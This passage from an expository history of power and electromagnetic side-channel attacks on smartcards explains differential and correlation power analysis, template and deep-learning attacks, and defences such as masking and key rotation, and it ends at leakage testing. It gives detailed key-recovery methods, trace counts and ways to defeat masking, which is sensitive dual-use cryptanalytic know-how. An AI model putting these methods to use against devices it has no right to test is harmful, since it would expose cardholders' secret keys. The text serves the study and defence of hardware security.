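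Once the attacker has found six key bits, he can reuse the same traces for the other seven S-boxes. After at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses he has 48 of the 56 key bits, and he can find the remaining eight by trying all 256 combinations. Each S-box has four output bits, so he can check each guess four times, once per bit. For triple DES, he first finds the key for the outermost encryption, uses it to remove that layer from the ciphertexts, and then attacks the next layer.

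The attacker needs little or no information about the card's program. He doesn't have to know when the card handles the bit, because he calculates the difference at every moment and a spike appears at the right one. In their 2011 paper, Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this with their 4,000 AES traces, which they sorted by one predicted bit for each of the 256 possible values of the first key byte. The right value, 103, produced large spikes. These began when the card first computed the bit and ended with the first round, after which the cipher had mixed the bit with others. Wrong values produced much smaller spikes or a nearly flat line.

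### Why wrong guesses fade

The difference that a wrong guess produces by chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* readings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With *m* traces in two equal groups, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Collecting a hundred times as many traces makes the noise ten times smaller. The spike from the right guess stays the same height, so with enough traces it stands out, however faint it is.

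Kocher and colleagues published differential traces from 1,000 encryptions in which the right guess produces clear spikes above modest noise. With 10,000 encryptions, they measured the effect of a single bit more precisely. It changed the card's current by about 40 microamps, or 2 millivolts across a 50-ohm resistor. Single readings at that moment varied by several times as much. If their standard deviation was 200 microamps, for example, the formula gives 4 microamps of remaining noise. That fits the published trace, whose values are less than a tenth as large where the bit has no effect.

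Some of the spikes from wrong guesses don't fade as more traces are averaged, because the bits calculated from a wrong guess can be slightly correlated with the real ones. When Messerges and colleagues used 1,300 traces to attack a card, a wrong guess produced spikes about half as high as those from the right one. The attacker therefore has to choose the guess with the largest spikes. Averaging also blurs the spike if the traces are poorly aligned, meaning that the card performs the same step at slightly different times in different traces.

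Kocher and colleagues report that a variant of differential power analysis (DPA) called automated template DPA found DES keys from most smartcards with fewer than 15 traces. They had extracted keys from almost 50 products, including some that were not smartcards. But they did not name the products and described the template method in only a sentence or two, so other researchers could not check these figures directly.

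### Motorola's measurements

Messerges and colleagues tested the basic method independently, working from a description on Cryptography Research's website. They examined several smartcards with 8-bit processors and got similar results from all of them. They presented these results in May 1999, before the CRYPTO paper appeared.

To measure the signal, they first had a card load different bytes from memory, so that between zero and eight lines of its data bus changed state, and averaged 500 traces to reduce the noise. Each additional line that changed raised the voltage across their 16-ohm resistor by about 6.5 millivolts, or a current of 0.4 milliamperes. This is close to Kömmerling and Kuhn's figure of 0.5 to 1 milliampere for a bus line, but ten times the 40 microamperes that Kocher and colleagues measured. The cards were different, and a bit that moves across a bus should leak more than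 one that stays inside the processor.

For the noise, they had a card encrypt the same input 5,000 times, averaged the traces and subtracted the average from a single trace. What remained had a standard deviation of 7.5 millivolts, slightly more than the signal from one bit. They then derived a formula for the ratio of signal to noise in a differential trace:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{8\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2(\alpha m + m - 1)}}$$

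Here ε is the signal from one bit, σ is the noise in a single trace, *N* is the number of traces, and *m* is the number of bits that the card handles at once. The variable α, which is close to zero, is the fraction of the trace that depends on the encrypted data. The term *m* − 1 accounts for the other seven bits in the byte, which change from one message to the next and so act as noise for an attacker who predicts only one bit.

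With the measured values and 1,000 traces, the formula gives a ratio of 7.5, and the experiments gave ratios between 7 and 10. An engineer could therefore estimate from a few simple measurements how many traces an attack on a particular card would need.

It also shows how hard it is to protect a card by adding noise, as some experts had proposed. Messerges and colleagues suggested adding enough noise that half of the noise peaks would be higher than the spike, which requires a ratio of about 0.67. By their formula, a designer who expects an attacker to collect 1,000 traces would have to increase the noise from 7.5 to about 108 millivolts. But an attacker who collected 100,000 traces would still reach a ratio of 6.7.

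Attackers could also increase the signal by predicting several bits at once. In a four-bit attack, they keep only the traces for which all four output bits of an S-box should be 1 or all four should be 0. This discards seven-eighths of the traces on average, but the signal is four times as large. The number of traces needed falls with the square of the signal, so the attacker has to keep only one-sixteenth as many traces as in a one-bit attack, which means collecting half as many. On a real card, the signal grew from 9.3 millivolts with one bit to 38.5 with four and 79.5 with eight.

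Predicting more bits can also make wrong guesses look more convincing. In a simulation of the four-bit attack, one wrong key produced as large a difference as the right key. An attacker who did not know whether to expect a positive or a negative spike might have to try both keys. Messerges and colleagues concluded that designers should test their defences against these stronger attacks as well as the basic one.

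### The effect on the card industry

Kocher said in his announcement that he and his colleagues did not believe any smartcard on the market was immune. According to SecureIDNews, the industry responded that the attack worked only in laboratories and that nobody had compromised a card in actual use. In *Kocher's power monitoring attack in NY Times*, Metzger (1998) complained to a cryptography mailing list about executives who had told the newspaper that they already knew about the attack and that it wasn't really a problem. Some card companies had known, because they had seen Kocher's demonstration or had patented defences against current measurements years before, but this did not make the cards already on sale any safer.

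Outside experts took the threat seriously. Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer, told Peterson (1998, *Power Cracking of Cash Card Codes*) that attackers with a relatively low budget could now obtain keys that had previously required a moderately well-equipped laboratory. Schneier (1998, *Crypto-Gram*) warned that every system was at risk if one person held the device and someone else owned the secrets inside it. He expected a good theory of how to defend such systems to take some time.

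Kocher pointed out that an attacker needs equipment attached to the card or very near it, so a card in a wallet is safe, though a lost or stolen one is not. Visa's electronic-cash system also monitored accounts for unusual activity, which might reveal a copied card. But Anderson explains in *Side Channels* that a criminal could build the measuring equipment into a payment terminal and attack the cards of unsuspecting customers. Once he had designed the terminal, each additional card would cost him very little.

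Anderson writes that the discovery delayed the use of smartcards in banking by two or three years while people worked on defences. He counts it among the few side-channel attacks that have caused billions of dollars in losses. He does not say which banks postponed their cards or how he arrived at the length of the delay.

SecureIDNews, a trade publication, however, reported in 2005 that within months all but the most security-minded people in the industry had forgotten about DPA. Corum's *Smart card vulnerability, license fees and patent law* (2009) describes a panic in June 1998 that quickly subsided after manufacturers had protected most of their chips. Stanford Magazine states that companies were able to announce a fix as soon as the news leaked.

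The whole industry is unlikely to have fixed the flaw immediately. Kocher told Yost that it was in the hardware and hard to repair, and Corum reports that Kocher was still demonstrating the attack to card executives in 1999. The trade accounts may not contradict Anderson, because the public could have lost interest long before engineers redesigned the chips, and Corum gives no date for the redesign. But those accounts don't mention a delay in issuing bank cards. Anderson followed smartcard security closely throughout the 1990s and his figure is plausible, but it is one expert's estimate.

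## Better sensors and better statistics after 2000

Differential power analysis (DPA) worked, but it required access to the card's supply line and left much of the information in each trace unused. In the early 2000s, researchers found another place to measure and better ways to use the measurements. From about 2016, they also trained neural networks to analyse traces. Researchers now use all of these techniques to attack neural networks.

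### Measuring the field above a chip

A power measurement captures the combined current of every circuit on the chip. But each current produces a magnetic field, which is strongest near the wire that carries it. A changing field induces a voltage in a nearby coil, so an attacker who holds a tiny coil over one part of the chip records mainly the activity of that part. The attacker also doesn't have to cut the supply line to insert a resistor.

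In *ElectroMagnetic Analysis (EMA)*, Quisquater and Samyde (2001) measured the field around a smartcard's processor and found that electromagnetic (EM) analysis did at least as well as power analysis. Gandolfi, Mourtel and Olivier reported further EM attacks the same year. Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues explain in *The EM Side–Channel(s)* that an attacker who wants the direct radiation of one circuit may have to open the chip's package and put a tiny probe very close to the source.

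In 2002 a team at IBM described an easier method that uses a radio receiver. A chip's clock radiates at its own frequency and at multiples of it. The circuits are so close together that data signals leak into the clock signal and change its strength, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio station's carrier wave. A receiver tuned to one of the multiples can recover the data signal.

Researchers tested a smartcard with a 3.68 MHz clock as it ran a 13-cycle loop about 283,000 times a second. A small metal plate near the chip picked up the direct radiation, but the clock signal was so much stronger that the loop was visible only on a logarithmic scale. They left the plate in place and tuned a receiver to the 41st multiple of the clock frequency, which made the loop easy to see.

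One probe can therefore pick up several signals, whereas the supply line gives only a total. To compare them, Agrawal and colleagues had a second card encrypt 2,000 random inputs with DES. They recorded its power consumption and its radiation at three frequencies, then calculated a differential trace for the same bit from each signal. The patterns of spikes clearly differed, so an attacker might find information in one signal that is missing from another. The researchers also found instructions that leak far more through radiation than through power, and used this leakage to defeat masking in a test program.

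The first card had an internal clock whose speed varied so that traces would not line up, as a defence against power analysis. When the team switched this defence on, the loop ran slower on average if the lowest bit of a certain byte was 1. They suspected that the clock shared an energy source with a circuit that this bit affected. The defence had created a new leak, because an attacker could now read the bit from the clock frequency.

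EM analysis also works at a distance. The team tested an encryption accelerator inside a web server and detected revealing signals up to 40 feet away. At 15 feet, they could make out the overall structure of an RSA-type calculation, but its secret exponent was only four bits long, so this was far from recovering a real key.

### Correlation power analysis

Basic DPA predicts a single bit, so the other bits the card handles at the same moment act as noise. Correlation power analysis (CPA), which Brier and colleagues published in 2004, predicts the whole byte. For each guess at part of the key, the attacker uses a leakage model to calculate how strongly the card should leak in each trace, then measures how well these predictions correlate with the recorded power.

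The leakage model is their Hamming-distance formula from the first section. The measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{N\sum W_i H_i - \sum W_i \sum H_i}{\sqrt{N\sum W_i^2 - \left(\sum W_i\right)^2}\;\sqrt{N\sum H_i^2 - \left(\sum H_i\right)^2}}$$

*N* is the number of traces, *Wᵢ* is the power at one moment in trace *i*, and *Hᵢ* is the predicted Hamming distance. The result is 1 if the points (*Hᵢ*, *Wᵢ*) lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The attacker calculates it for every guess and every moment in the trace, then ranks the guesses by their highest values.

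Suppose an AES card has a key byte of 67, and its power consumption follows the Hamming weight of the S-box output. The table shows invented power readings for eight messages, with the predictions from the right key guess and two wrong ones.

| Message byte | 00 | 01 | 02 | 03 | 04 | 05 | 06 | 07 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 17 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 24 | 18 | 23 | 17 | |
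| Prediction for key byte 67 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Prediction for key byte 66 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | −0.28 |
| Prediction for key byte 00 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.23 |

The attacker doesn't need to know how much power one flipped bit uses or how much the rest of the chip consumes, because neither affects the correlation as long as both stay constant.

Brier and colleagues tested the method on an 8-bit card running DES. With only 40 traces, the right guess came first for all eight S-boxes, with correlations of 87% to 92%, compared with 67% to 77% for the best wrong guesses. On a 32-bit chip with 100 traces, the right guesses had lower correlations, between 47% and 82%, but still came first every time. The conditions were favourable because the team already knew how the programs stored their S-boxes and which value each result replaced.

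### Why some wrong guesses do not fade

Brier and colleagues call the lasting spikes that wrong guesses can produce in DPA "ghost peaks", and trace them to two causes.

One cause of large spikes for wrong key guesses is the cipher itself. For the fifth S-box of DES, two particular key guesses predict the same leftmost output bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. If one of them is right, the other will sort seven-eighths of the traces correctly and produce a large spike too.

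The other cause is that programmers often save memory by storing the four-bit outputs of two DES S-boxes in one byte. The eight bits are then no longer independent, and the neighbours of the predicted bit can shrink the true spike or enlarge a false one. On the 8-bit card, the byte also replaced an instruction code, B7, on the bus. Where B7 had a 1, a new 0 flipped the bit and a new 1 did not, so three of the four bits from the first S-box gave negative spikes for the right guess. Collecting far more than 200 traces did not change the ranking of the guesses.

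CPA includes these effects in its predictions, provided the attacker knows or can guess the value that the new one replaces. Brier and colleagues show that he can find it by trying all 256 bytes. If a candidate has *k* wrong bits out of *m*, the correlation falls to

$$\rho \cdot \frac{m-2k}{m}$$

One wrong bit in a byte therefore lowers the correlation by a quarter. Attackers usually target the S-box rather than the earlier step, where AES combines the message with the key by exclusive-or. At that earlier step, wrong guesses for the key byte and for the value being replaced can cancel out, so the attacker learns only a combination of the two. The S-box removes this ambiguity by scrambling the bits.

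CPA's disadvantage is that it needs a reasonable leakage model. Brier and colleagues concede that DPA remains useful for some hard-wired circuits whose behaviour an attacker cannot model. A model can also become less accurate with distance. Sauvage, Meynard and colleagues applied CPA to the radiation from an unprotected AES circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and attacked it from up to 50 centimetres away. The Hamming distance model described the leakage well close to the chip, but less and less well as they moved the antenna away.

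### How many traces an attacker needs

The noise in a single trace largely determines the size of an attack. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance that the predicted value causes in the power readings, divided by the variance from everything else. (The Motorola team in the previous section used the term differently, for the height of a spike compared with the noise left after averaging.) From the formulas of Brier and colleagues, it follows that the right guess has a correlation of

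$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/\text{SNR}}}$$

The correlations of unrelated wrong guesses scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. If the attacker wants the right guess to reach four times this value, enough to stand out from 255 others in most cases, he needs about

$$N = \frac{16}{\rho^2} = 16\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right)$$

| SNR | Correlation of the right guess | Traces needed |
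|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 176 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1,616 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 16,016 |

Once the noise dominates, an SNR ten times lower requires about ten times as many traces.

By the same reasoning, CPA needs fewer traces when the attacker predicts more bits. If the attacker predicts only *l* of the *m* bits that the chip handles together, the correlation is multiplied by √(*l*/*m*). For one bit in eight, this factor is about 0.35, so the attack needs eight times as many traces as it would with all eight bits. Brier and colleagues checked the rule on a 32-bit chip by predicting only four bits. They expected a correlation of about 26% and measured 20%.

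On the AES card from the first section, one bit changed the average reading by 5 units. According to Kocher and colleagues, all the readings together had a standard deviation of 10.66 units. These figures give a correlation of 0.23, so an attack on the single bit would need about 290 traces. If all eight bits leaked equally and in the same direction, predicting the whole byte would reduce that to about 36.

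Mangard's *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (2004) describes a method for estimating how a combination of hardware defences will change the number of traces an attacker needs. Chip designers can use it to compare options before they build the chip.

### Template attacks

Neither DPA nor CPA helps if the attacker can record only one trace with a given key. In 2002, Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, in *Template Attacks*, described a method for this situation. The attacker needs a second device, identical to the victim's, that he can program himself. With this device he learns in advance what each key value looks like, including its typical noise:

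1. Choose a short part of the computation that depends on only a few key bits. Record about 1,000 traces on the second device for each possible value of those bits.
2. Average the traces for each value.
3. Compare the averages and keep only the moments at which they differ strongly.
4. Subtract the average from each trace to get its noise. For each key value, calculate how much the noise varies at every chosen moment and how the noise at any two moments varies together.

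The average and the table of variances and covariances form the template for that key value. The attacker then records one trace from the victim, subtracts each template's average from it, and asks how probable the remaining noise would be under that template. If the noise follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, its probability density is

$$p(\mathbf{n}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma|}}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{n}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{n}\right)$$

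Here **n** is the list of noise values at the *d* chosen moments, Σ is the table of covariances and |Σ| is its determinant. The best guess is the key value that gives the highest result.

The covariances matter because noise often affects several readings in the same way. Suppose key value A gives average readings of 10 and 10 at two moments, and key value B gives 11 and 9. The noise is larger than these differences, but it usually shifts both readings by about the same amount. The victim's trace shows 13 and 11. The first reading alone is closer to B's average, and the second alone is closer to A's. Together they clearly favour B, because B would require noise of 2 at both moments, while A would require unequal noise of 3 and 1.

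Chari and colleagues tested the method on RC4, a cipher that uses the key to shuffle a table of 256 bytes, then generates a stream of random-looking bytes from it. An attacker may see the shuffling only once per key and cannot feed in different messages the way a DPA attacker would. Single power traces from two runs with the same key could differ more than traces from two runs with different keys. Clear differences between keys appeared only after averaging several dozen traces.

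The experiment used ten similar values for the first key byte and readings from 42 moments in the trace. A model that treated the readings as independent misclassified some values up to 35% of the time. When the model included their covariances, it identified the byte correctly from a single trace in 99.3% of cases on average, and in 98.1% for the hardest value.

To recover a longer key, the attacker keeps every candidate whose probability is close to the best one, extends each by another byte, and tests the longer candidates on a longer part of the trace. A small error in the key affects more and more of the later computation, so wrong candidates soon drop out. The team estimated that with all 256 byte values possible, the shortlist would include the right byte 98.67% of the time and contain 1.29 candidates on average. If these figures held for every byte, the correct 16-byte key would be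 among the roughly 60 final candidates about 81% of the time. But they tested only selected values of the first two bytes, and they do not mention trying their templates on a second chip, which would have shown whether small manufacturing differences matter.

"Template Attacks" (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) calls its method the strongest form of side-channel attack possible in an information-theoretic sense. That holds only if the templates describe the noise accurately, which takes a lot of data. At 1,000 traces per template, covering all 256 values of one byte takes 256,000 traces. A template that covers 42 points in time also requires estimating 903 distinct variances and covariances, and one that covers 700 points requires 245,350.

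*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey by Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), describes the stochastic model, which takes less work to build than full templates. The attacker assumes that each of the eight S-box output bits adds its own fixed amount to the power, and estimates those amounts from traces recorded with a single key. This requires nine numbers for each moment, one per bit plus a constant, instead of 256 averages. The model is less detailed than full templates but more flexible than a Hamming weight, which treats all bits alike.

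### Neural networks as the attacker's tool

Attackers can also replace the templates with their own neural network, but the target is still an ordinary cipher. Researchers began trying simpler forms of machine learning around 2011 and turned to deep neural networks, which have many layers, around 2016.

The attack keeps the two phases of a template attack. In the first phase, the attacker records traces on a device whose key he knows, so he can calculate the S-box output for each one. He trains the network to take a trace as input and give a probability for each of the 256 possible outputs. In the second phase, he feeds it traces from the victim. For every guess *k* at the key byte, he looks up the probability that the network gave to the value this guess predicts, and adds the logarithms over all traces:

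$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(S[X_i \oplus k] \mid T_i\right)$$

*Xᵢ* is the message byte and *Tᵢ* is the trace. The attacker picks the guess with the highest score. One trace may give the right guess only a slight advantage, but the advantage accumulates over many traces.

A neural network doesn't require the assumption that noise is Gaussian, and it can learn which points in time matter. With convolutional layers, it can also recognise a pattern that arrives a little early or late, which helps against cards that insert random delays.

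Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the known S-box outputs the highest possible probability. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis* (Masure, Dumas and Prouff, 2020) shows that this is equivalent to maximising an estimate of how much information about the secret the network extracts from each trace. A random key byte contains eight bits of information, so an attacker who extracts a hundredth of a bit per trace needs at least about 800 traces.

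Results were hard to compare at first. In *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database*, Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues (2020) complain that authors often kept the settings of their networks secret. To give everyone the same test, the team had released the ASCAD dataset with an earlier version of the paper, *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018). The dataset contains EM traces of AES on an 8-bit microcontroller, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for the attack, each with 700 readings. There are only about 195 training traces for each S-box output, far fewer than the 1,000 that Chari and colleagues typically used for a template.

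The electronics company Thales pointed out in a 2019 talk that template attacks had worked on the ASCAD traces, even though the AES program in ASCAD uses masking. Masking hides the secret from single readings, but templates also use the way readings vary together. A successful deep-learning attack on these traces therefore does not by itself prove the power of deep learning.

Tests on better-protected devices are more impressive. *Deep Learning to Evaluate Secure RSA Implementations* (Carbone, Conin and colleagues, 2019) reports several successful attacks on a protected RSA program running on a chip whose arithmetic unit was certified at level EAL4+ of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Three expert teams carried out the analysis, so it is little evidence of what an amateur could do. *Deep Learning based Side Channel* (Maghrebi, 2019) reports that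 deep-learning attacks remained very effective against programs that combined several defences, both in simulations and on a ChipWhisperer, a board for side-channel experiments.

Researchers still use ASCAD to test new methods. *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025) trains its models on both the original dataset and a harder version with varying keys. The original uses one key throughout, so each message byte always goes with the same S-box output. A network could learn to recognise the message byte, which is not secret, and appear to recover the key only because the attack traces use the same key as the training traces. Varying the key during training prevents this. Both versions come from a simple 8-bit chip, so even excellent results on them are weak evidence about processors that perform thousands of operations at once.

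## How the smartcard industry defended its chips

A company that issues smartcards cannot stop its customers from measuring them, so it has to make the measurements less useful. Designers can use hiding, which weakens the signal or adds noise, or masking, which splits every secret value into random pieces. They can also replace the key before an attacker has collected enough measurements to recover it.

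### Hiding the signal

Besides keeping the key from deciding which instructions run, programmers can choose instructions that leak little, as Kocher and colleagues advise.

Circuit designers can also try to make the current independent of the data. In one common design, two wires carry each bit. Both start every clock cycle at zero, then one rises for a 1 and the other for a 0, so either value should draw the same current. But the wires differ slightly in length, in the strength of the transistors that drive them and in the interference they pick up from nearby wires. Design software may also alter the layout after an engineer has balanced it. The current therefore still depends slightly on the data, and an attacker can detect this by averaging over enough traces.

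Designers can also add circuits that draw a random amount of current. The number of traces an attacker needs again grows with the square of the noise, but the attacker can filter out noise that isn't at the same frequencies as the signal.

Random timing makes the traces harder to line up. The card can vary its clock, insert pauses and dummy operations, or shuffle the order of its steps. Suppose the step the attacker wants to measure can occur at any of 16 moments. At each moment the average signal is only a sixteenth as strong, which would require 16² = 256 times as many traces. However, the attacker can add up the readings from all 16 moments. The sum always contains the full signal and only √16 = 4 times as much noise, so 16 times as many traces are enough. This is why Kocher and colleagues rate random timing below added noise. Dummy operations may also look different from real ones, which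 lets the attacker cut them out of the trace. On the card that IBM tested, the varying clock itself leaked a bit.

### Changing the key between transactions

If a card uses each key only a few times, the attacker has few traces to average. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a device that destroys its 256-bit key after ten operations. Even if each operation leaked 6.4 bits, the attacker would still lack 192 bits, far too many to guess.

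A useful card has to work more than ten times, so it needs a supply of new keys. Kocher (2005), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, proposes that the card and the bank's server replace the key before every transaction by passing it through SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. What an attacker has learned about the old key then tells him almost nothing about the new one. If each update leaks at most *L*₀ bits and each transaction at most *L*₁, the remaining security in bits is

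$$256 - 2L_0 - L_1$$

*L*₀ counts twice because every key takes part in two updates, first as the result and then as the starting point. If all three leaks were 20 bits, the attacker would still face 196 unknown bits. By contrast, Kocher and colleagues write that an attacker can break even conventional protocols that leak only a billionth of a bit per operation, by adding up the leaks over many operations.

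Repeated hashing requires both sides to keep count. For devices without a server, such as secure radios, Kocher describes a tree of keys instead. The two devices agree on a fresh 128-bit number and go through its bits in turn, transforming their shared key with one function for each 0 and another for each 1. The final result is the key for that session. An attacker can watch the same transformation many times, but it takes no changing message as input, so he has no basis for sorting the traces.

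Bank cards also change keys. According to Anderson's *Side Channels*, version 4.1 of EMV, the payment protocol for chip cards, requires a new session key for each transaction, which the card derives by encrypting a counter under its permanent master key. But Kocher had warned that such schemes remain open to differential power analysis (DPA). The attacker can predict the counter, and the card encrypts each new value under the same master key, so he can attack that step instead. If a card could do this 65,536 times and had to leak no more than 64 bits in total, it could leak only about a thousandth of a bit each time, a limit that Kocher and colleagues consider unrealistic.

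They also say that EMV uses key trees, which does not match Anderson's description. The method may have changed between versions of the specification.

### Masking one bit

Masking lets the card keep the same key but never handle a secret value directly. To store a secret bit *x*, the card generates a random bit *r* and stores two shares, *x* ⊕ *r* and *r*.

| Secret bit *x* | Random bit *r* | *x* ⊕ *r* |
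|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each share equals 1 half the time, whether *x* is 0 or 1. The average power while the card handles either share is therefore the same for both values of *x*, so an attacker who examines one moment at a time learns nothing about *x*. Blinding protects RSA in a similar way.

The programmer has to keep the shares *x* ⊕ *r* and *r* apart. If the card overwrites one with the other in the same register, the stored bit flips exactly when *x* is 1. A chip that leaks the Hamming distance between a register's old and new values therefore reveals *x*, and this one instruction undoes the masking.

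Louis Goubin and Jacques Patarin, who worked for the French computer company Bull, proposed the method for DES in 1999. Goubin and Patarin (1999), in *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, call it "duplication". Most steps of the cipher are easy to adapt. To combine two masked values by exclusive-or, for instance, the card combines their first shares and then their second shares. The S-boxes are harder because the card would normally need the real value to look up the result. One solution, which Kocher and colleagues describe, is to prepare a scrambled table for each encryption:

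$$S'[i] = S[i \oplus r_0] \oplus r_1$$

The card looks up the masked value *x* ⊕ *r*₀ and gets S[*x*] ⊕ *r*₁, which is the right answer under a new mask.

Goubin and Patarin used fixed tables that take both shares as input. This increases the input from 6 bits to 12, and the full set of tables takes 32 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for the ordinary S-boxes, which was too much for a smartcard. They reduced it to 512 bytes by combining the shares under a secret transformation φ, so that the card computes φ(*x*) without computing *x*. But a given *x* always produces the same φ(*x*), so this version relies on keeping φ secret, whereas full masking relies on fresh random numbers. They claimed a proof of security only in what they called a "local" and restricted sense.

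### Combining two moments

They presented the method in August 1999 at the first workshop on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES), in Worcester, Massachusetts. CHES became the main annual meeting for research on side channels, and both academics and makers of chips and cards took part. At the second workshop, a year later, Thomas Messerges of Motorola showed how to defeat masking.

Neither share alone reveals *x*, but the two are equal when *x* is 0 and different when *x* is 1. A second-order attack therefore takes two readings from each trace, one for each share, and combines them. In *Using Second-Order Power Analysis to Attack DPA Resistant Software*, Messerges (2000) subtracts one reading from the other and ignores the sign. With one-bit shares and no noise, the result is 0 when *x* is 0 and one unit when *x* is 1. If the sign were kept, the differences of +1 and −1 when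 *x* is 1 would cancel out on average.

Messerges tested the attack on an ST16 smartcard that XORed a masked message byte with a key byte. Without masking, each bit of the key byte took fewer than 50 traces to find. With masking, most bits still took fewer than 50, but one took about 2,500. He made the task easier by assuming that the attacker knew exactly when the card handled each share.

Six years later, Oswald, Mangard and colleagues at Graz University of Technology removed that assumption in *Practical Second-Order DPA Attacks for Masked Smart Card Implementations of Block Ciphers* (2006). They chose a stretch of the trace that probably contained both moments and calculated the difference between every pair of readings in it. A stretch of 1,000 readings gives 499,500 differences. They then ran an ordinary correlation attack on the longer trace formed by these differences.

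The prediction uses the fact that masks cancel. If the input and output of an S-box carry the same mask *m*, then

$$(a \oplus m) \oplus (b \oplus m) = a \oplus b$$

The attacker can calculate the Hamming weight of *a* ⊕ *b* for each key guess without knowing *m*. For whole bytes, this weight predicts the difference in power only roughly, with a correlation of 0.24 even without noise. From this correlation, the team calculated that they should need at most 462 traces. In practice, they broke a masked AES program on an 8-bit microcontroller with no more than 400.

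### Why more shares help

These chips were simple and leaked strongly. Masking works much better when the readings are noisy, because combining the readings also multiplies their noise.

Suppose a designer splits one bit into *d* shares, and the attacker knows when the card handles each of them. He subtracts the average from each reading and multiplies the *d* readings together. If a single reading would have a correlation of ρ with its own share, the product has a correlation of only ρ^*d* with the secret bit. The rule from the previous section, 16/ρ² traces, then becomes

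$$N = \frac{16}{\rho^{2d}} = 16\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right)^d$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of one reading, again measured in variances.

| SNR | No masking | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 176 | 1,936 | 21,296 |
| 0.01 | 1,616 | 163,216 | about 16.5 million |

Each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by about a hundred on the noisiest of these chips but only doubles it on the least noisy, so a designer who relies on masking also needs noise. Suresh Chari and colleagues at IBM had already suggested in 1999 using any number of shares. Messerges reports that they proved the attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of shares.

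A designer still has to check that no step of the program accidentally brings the shares together. By 2003, other researchers had broken some of the early masking schemes, and none had a general proof of security. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, supplied a method that works for any circuit. They imagine an attacker who can read any *t* wires in each clock cycle, and they split every bit into 2*t* + 1 shares. The hard part is the AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. To find *a* AND *b*, the circuit has to multiply every share of *a* by every share of *b* and add up the products, but some partial sums would reveal information about the inputs. Ishai and colleagues therefore add a fresh random bit to one product before adding the next:

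$$z_{j,i} = (z_{i,j} \oplus a_i b_j) \oplus a_j b_i$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the random bit. The order set by the brackets matters because the circuit must never compute the sum of the two products without this bit.

An AND gate needs 3 shares, 9 products and 3 random bits for *t* = 1, and 11 shares, 121 products and 55 random bits for *t* = 5. The circuit grows in proportion to *t*², so the overhead is large but predictable. The model fits an attacker with a few needles on the chip better than one with a resistor in the supply line, who sees every wire at once but only through noise. Chari and colleagues had analysed the second kind of attacker.

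### Patents and licences

Companies quickly sought patents on these ideas. Goubin and Patarin's paper carries the note "Patents Pending". Anderson writes that Kocher's firm, Cryptography Research, patented many of the best defences and eventually licensed them to most makers of cryptographic products. Rambus, a chip-technology company with a large licensing business of its own, bought the firm in 2011.

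Cryptography Research also tested other companies' products and developed its own measuring system, the DPA Workstation. It therefore earned money from defences against an attack it had discovered, and it strongly influenced how the industry tested those defences.

### Testing by experts

A buyer can't tell from a data sheet whether a card's defences work. The simplest test is to give the card to a laboratory and see whether it can extract the key. Kocher calls this black-box testing and reports that most products Cryptography Research examined failed it. The result depends on the laboratory, though, and he writes that vendors had been known to choose weak ones, which charged less and passed more products. A card that resists a set of standard attacks may also be broken by someone who knows how its defences work.

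Kocher preferred to give evaluators the complete design so they could switch off the random defences, measure the underlying leak, and work out how much each defence reduces it. Even a test like this gives little assurance if a card lets an attacker record millions of encryptions under one AES key, because no laboratory can show that the leak is small enough. For the highest assurance, he wanted protocols that tolerate a stated amount of leakage, so that evaluators have a definite limit to check.

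Bank cards usually go through attack-based evaluation under Common Criteria or EMVCo's own programme. Evaluators try the most effective attacks they know and rate the difficulty of each successful one, counting the time, equipment, expertise and inside knowledge it required. A certificate therefore means that the laboratory found no attack below a certain difficulty, and researchers have since broken certified chips. An expert group called JHAS decides which attacks matter, but Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, complain that its list is not public. They also consider the approach unsustainable because the number of known attacks keeps growing.

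### A test without an attack

At a NIST workshop in 2011, Cryptography Research proposed testing for leakage without trying to recover a key. The method became known as test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). In *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) argue that testers would not need to keep up with the latest attacks and different laboratories should get the same results.

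In the best-known version, the laboratory records one group of traces while the device encrypts the same message over and over, and another while it encrypts random messages. If the power does not depend on the data, the two groups should have the same average at every moment. The laboratory checks this with Welch's *t*-test:

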